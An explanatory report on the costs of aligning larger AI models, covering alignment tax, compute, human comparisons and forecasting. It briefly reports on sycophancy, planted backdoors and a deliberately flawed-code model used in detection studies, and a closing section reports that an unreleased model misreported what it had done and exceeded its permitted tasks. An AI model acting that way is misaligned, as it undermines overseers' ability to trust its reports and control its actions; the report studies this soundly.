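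Collecting new comparisons during training could reduce overoptimisation. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained preference model, adds b × d × log k to the gain. If a is 1, b is 0.4 and d is 4, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.78 to 2.89. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. New labels from the same raters would also repeat their misjudgements.

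Better-informed raters would address those misjudgements more directly. Chandna and colleagues' rerun is encouraging, but it gave more information to models, not people. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters should not label responses to their own prompts, because a person who holds a false belief may prefer the response that shares it. They have not tested this either. Developers can also subtract points for agreement from the preference model's score. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found that this reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling, but it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

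The case for AI-assisted raters is the least tested. Models can help people find errors by writing critiques, generating test cases or debating each other, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried such methods on subtle, misleading errors. They instead tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than chance on the RLHF policies. An AI assistant may also share the policy's blind spots, as the evaluator in the story-writing experiments may have. To keep preference scores meaningful as policies grow, raters' help would have to improve at least as fast as the policies' ability to produce errors that people miss. None of these studies measured whether it does across model sizes.

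## What the trends say about the cost of aligning larger assistants

Aligning an assistant takes computing power and people to judge its responses, and it may make the model worse at other tasks. The computing power, human work and loss of ability can change in different directions as models grow, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Lost ability in small and large models

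Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax of a prompt containing 14 example conversations. They had code models of different sizes write Python functions with and without the prompt. Smaller models did significantly worse with it, apparently because it confused them, while the 13B and 52B models did noticeably better. On Lambada, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, and the loss did not depend much on model size. Formatting the passages differently changed the Lambada scores far more than adding the prompt did.

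A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is a mild test of whether alignment reduces ability. Bai and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. When the prompt included no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of small models and raised that of the 13B and 52B models (an alignment bonus). When the prompt included worked examples, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF. RLHF may have taught them to recognise what kind of answer is expected, which worked examples also show.

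The results on programming fit this reading. The team applied RLHF to code models, with feedback that contained very little code. Small models again got worse and large ones got better. But a code model given only a suitable prompt did slightly better than one trained with RLHF, so RLHF probably drew out an ability the model already had.

Bai and colleagues mention that some of the small models' tax could come from a poor match between the preference data and those models' own responses, since nearly all the data came from 52B models, as in the red-teaming study. The team's multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The size at which the tax turns into a bonus may therefore differ with other data and tests.

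Larger models also handled conflicting goals better. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training preference models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model.

### Newer measurements of the tax

Neither Anthropic study shows whether preference training reduces ability more than imitation does. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering this, because its experiments started from a model that had already learned to imitate assistant conversations. Any further loss of ability therefore came from preference training.

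A 3B OpenLLaMA model trained by rejection sampling showed a substantial alignment tax. As its preference score rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined. Stopping training early or penalising large changes to the parameters reduced both the tax and the gain in preference score.

The best compromise was to average the model's parameters from before and after preference training. If a parameter was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average would set it to 0.4. Lin and colleagues then refined the method by varying the proportions by layer. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. Developers can use this method to recover some lost ability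 without another long training run, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not recover all of it.

The tax can also differ greatly between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4B Qwen model eight times with a version of DPO that included an imitation term. Yuan tested it on three tasks involving company filings, before and after this training:

| Task | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
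|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | −0.55 |
| Write a structured request to a software tool | −3.52 |
| Sort a query by answering with one of five labels | −30 |

The average loss is about 11 points, but the loss on each task is not close to that average. In most training pairs, the preferred response was an analysis of roughly 200 words. The largest loss was on the task that required the shortest answers, but three tasks are too few to show that the difference in format caused it.

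Scoring rules can also create an apparent alignment tax. Partway through training, Yuan's model scored 61.6% on extraction under exact matching, but 98.8% when the scorer also accepted equivalent answers, such as "1" for "Item 1". A study that used only exact matching would have reported a sharp drop in ability, when the model had mostly changed how it wrote its answers.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports lower benchmark scores for models aligned during pretraining. Models whose pretraining text included more discussion of well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average, but pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to measure how much scores vary by chance from run to run.

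Lin's team and Yuan found alignment taxes in models with only 3 to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't contradict the bonus at 13B and 52B. Cost is one reason researchers stay in this range. Lin's team chose a 3B model partly because it was cheaper to train than a 7B one, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7B to 8B models partly because they fit the researchers' computing budget. In Canale's summary of published size trends, the only evidence that the tax shrinks with size comes from the two Anthropic studies. Their finding is encouraging for large assistants, but researchers need to repeat it on current models, with an imitation-trained baseline at each size.

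### Computing power

Preference training used to take a small share of the computing power needed to train a model. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day, to train their 6.7B summariser with reinforcement learning. For the 175B InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 60 petaflop/s-days for RLHF and 4.9 for imitation. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so imitation used 0.13% as much computing power as pretraining, and RLHF used 1.6%.

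RLHF needs more computation per token than imitation because several models process each response. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, and training it takes about 6N. Suppose the policy, reference, preference and value models are all the same size. Generating a token with the policy and running it through the other three models takes 8N operations, and training the policy and value models on it takes another 12N. The total of 20N is more than three times the 6N for imitation. Best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 responses and picks one using an equally large preference model, takes 64N operations for each token the user sees, 32 times as many as generating a single response.

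Fine-tuning's share of computation need not rise with model size, because the computation for both pretraining and fine-tuning grows in proportion to N. Bai and colleagues trained their preference models for one pass through a main dataset of about 140,000 comparisons. Each comparison had two texts of at most 1,024 tokens, for a total of no more than 287 million tokens. Pretraining used 400 billion, so fine-tuning the preference model took at most 0.07% as much computation at every size. If a developer made the model ten times as large, pretrained it on ten times as much text and kept the same comparisons, that maximum would fall to 0.007%.

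But a larger model may need more alignment training to reach the same standard. Canale models the effort required as

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the model's size and a and α are constants for a particular risk, training method and test. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, alignment takes a falling share when α is below 1 and a rising share when it is above 1. In Canale's Qwen2.5 experiments, α was close to zero for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions. An exponent of 0.48 means that the 144-fold increase in size from the smallest model to the largest requires about 11 times as much fine-tuning compute, which is one thirteenth as large a share of the budget.

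The estimated exponent for sycophancy was 0.89, or 0.83 with two additional runs at the largest size, and Canale considers it too uncertain to classify. For false answers and risky dispositions, the exponents also rose towards 1 among the larger models. Removing a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) took only 128 to 256 examples when the researcher knew the trigger. When the training did not target the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Compute is therefore a poor measure of the effort alignment requires when developers don't know what they need to fix. The tests had only two answer choices, so the exponents may not apply to RLHF on conversations.

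The early compute shares are also a poor guide to how much compute developers use now. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, increasingly includes reinforcement learning that improves reasoning or teaches a model to act as an agent, so its total compute can grow without any increase in preference training. As an invented example, if reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as pretraining and one fifth of that went to human preferences, preference training would use only 2% as much. Even a run that developers call RLHF may mix these purposes. About 60% of Hou and colleagues' data was maths and code, so counting the whole run as alignment would overstate the compute used for alignment.

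### Human judgement

A larger model may make better use of a small number of human comparisons, and it doesn't necessarily need more of them. Askell and colleagues tested this with preference model pre-training, an extra stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons. The preference model first learns from millions of pairs that already exist online, which in their experiments came from votes on StackExchange answers and Reddit comments, and from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. It then trains on a much smaller set of comparisons that reflect what the developer wants.

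The team averaged the results over the summarisation comparisons, HellaSwag and the five Ethics datasets. With 500 pairs for the final stage, the extra stage of training on public data significantly improved models with more than about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped large models, but less. Public data is therefore most useful to a developer who has a large model and few human comparisons.

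The best form of public data was surprising, given that preference models had their advantage over imitation on ranked data. The team converted each ranked pair, in which A was better than B, into two separate binary comparisons:

- A labeled "good" beats A labeled "bad"
- B labeled "bad" beats B labeled "good"

After this conversion, accuracy on the final tasks averaged 5 points higher with 500 pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that training on ranked data teaches the model a detailed ranking that may be wrong for the next task. If Reddit users preferred jokes to careful explanations, for example, the model would have to unlearn that ranking before it could judge an assistant's answers. Binary training teaches it useful features without fixing the ranking so firmly. A small experiment with artificial data appeared to support this explanation.

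The extra stage replaces some human work with computation. If texts average 500 tokens, a million ranked pairs become two million binary pairs, or 2 billion tokens. Training on them once takes 0.5% as much computation as pretraining on 400 billion tokens, at any model size.

Some human work still has to be repeated as assistants improve. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons, including 22,000 over about five weeks when they updated the assistant roughly weekly. Better responses were evidently harder to tell apart, since the final preference model was right on 74% of unseen pairs from the original assistant, 70% of pairs from a best-of-N assistant and 67% of pairs from the updated RLHF assistants.

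The team tested whether newer comparisons were worth collecting by training two 52B assistants on equal amounts of data. One used only comparisons of the original assistant's responses, while the other used an even mixture from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture. A developer who reuses old comparisons for a much better model may therefore save money but get a worse assistant.

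Raghavendra and colleagues cite a price of $0.67 per human comparison, at which 162,000 comparisons would cost about $109,000. Labels written by a language model can be much cheaper. If a model costs $5 per million tokens and processes 1,500 tokens to compare two responses, each label would cost $0.0075, about one ninetieth of the human price. The saving would be smaller with a more expensive model or longer responses.

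AI labels can be cheaper overall even if they are less accurate. When label errors are random, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the share of labels that are correct. A developer would need 2.25 times as many labels at 70% accuracy as at 80%, which would offset little of a ninetyfold difference in price. But this calculation fails if the labeling model, like human raters, keeps missing the same errors, because more labels would reinforce those mistakes.

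### Why a preference score does not give a cost

A preference score measures how much a model improves, but the cost of aligning it depends on how much work it takes to reach a particular standard. Suppose the log-odds of an acceptable response rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in comparisons. The figures below are invented, and the starting log-odds are those after a single comparison.

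| Model | Starting log-odds | Gain per tenfold increase | Comparisons needed for 88% acceptable | Comparisons needed for 95% acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Large | 1 | 0.4 | About 300 | 100,000 |

The large model improves more slowly, but it reaches either standard with fewer comparisons because it starts closer. If the developer accepts 88% from the small model but requires 95% from the large one, because people use the large one for more serious work, the large model needs ten times as many comparisons as the small one. The large model can therefore need fewer or more comparisons than the small one, depending on the standard set for each, even if neither model's rate of improvement changes.

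The time needed to check each comparison may also change. If the number of comparisons grew as N^0.3 and the time per comparison grew as N^0.4, total human effort would grow as N^0.7. A preference score doesn't measure either exponent. Overoptimisation can also raise the score while the share of acceptable responses falls.

### A worked forecast

InstructGPT's RLHF used 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. To forecast how much compute RLHF would need for a larger model, a developer has to assume how this share changes. The table compares a constant share with one that doubles each time pretraining compute grows tenfold. Compute is in petaflop/s-days.

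| Pretraining compute | RLHF cost, constant share | RLHF cost, rising share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 60 (1.6%) | 60 (1.6%) |
| 364,000 | 6,000 (1.6%) | 24,000 (6.6%) |
| 36.4 million | 600,000 (1.6%) | 9.6 million (26%) |

Both forecasts fit the original measurement perfectly, but they differ by a factor of 4 after a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute and by a factor of 16 after a ten-thousandfold increase. In the first forecast, alignment still takes little compute compared with pretraining. In the second, it takes more than a quarter as much compute as pretraining and would affect how large a model the developer could train.

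A second measurement would help only if both models had to meet the same standard. OpenAI chose to use 60 petaflop/s-days on InstructGPT, which may have been more or less than it needed. If a company later used a larger share of training compute to align a larger model, alignment might have become harder, or the company might have wanted a better assistant.

Measurements at several small sizes can also be misleading. Canale proves that when the total cost is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the exponent for large ones. Suppose alignment initially takes 1% of a budget that grows in proportion to model size N. Nine tenths of that 1% goes to a problem whose cost grows as N^0.5, and one tenth to a problem whose cost grows as N^1.2. Alignment's share of the budget falls to 0.34% for a model 100 times as large, then rises to 0.64% at 10,000 times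 the original size and 1.6% at a million times, because the second problem comes to dominate the alignment cost and grows faster than the budget.

A useful forecast would track each risk separately, set the standard in advance and include models close in size to the one being forecast. It should also measure compute, human work and lost ability individually, since a developer can often reduce one by increasing another.

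### Alignment problems can delay a release

Alignment problems can also cause long delays, even when alignment training is cheap. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

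The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed less "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. Greater persistence makes an agent more useful, but may also make it more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. If so, training for one quality users want made another harder to achieve. OpenAI has not publicly established this as the cause.

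The case shows that a developer can finish most of the work on a model and still be unable to release it on time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and use it for more reinforcement learning, which will add computing costs to the cost of the delay. The case doesn't show that larger models are harder to align, because OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, and successive models can differ in their data, training and purpose as well as their size. The coverage also doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of other reinforcement learning.
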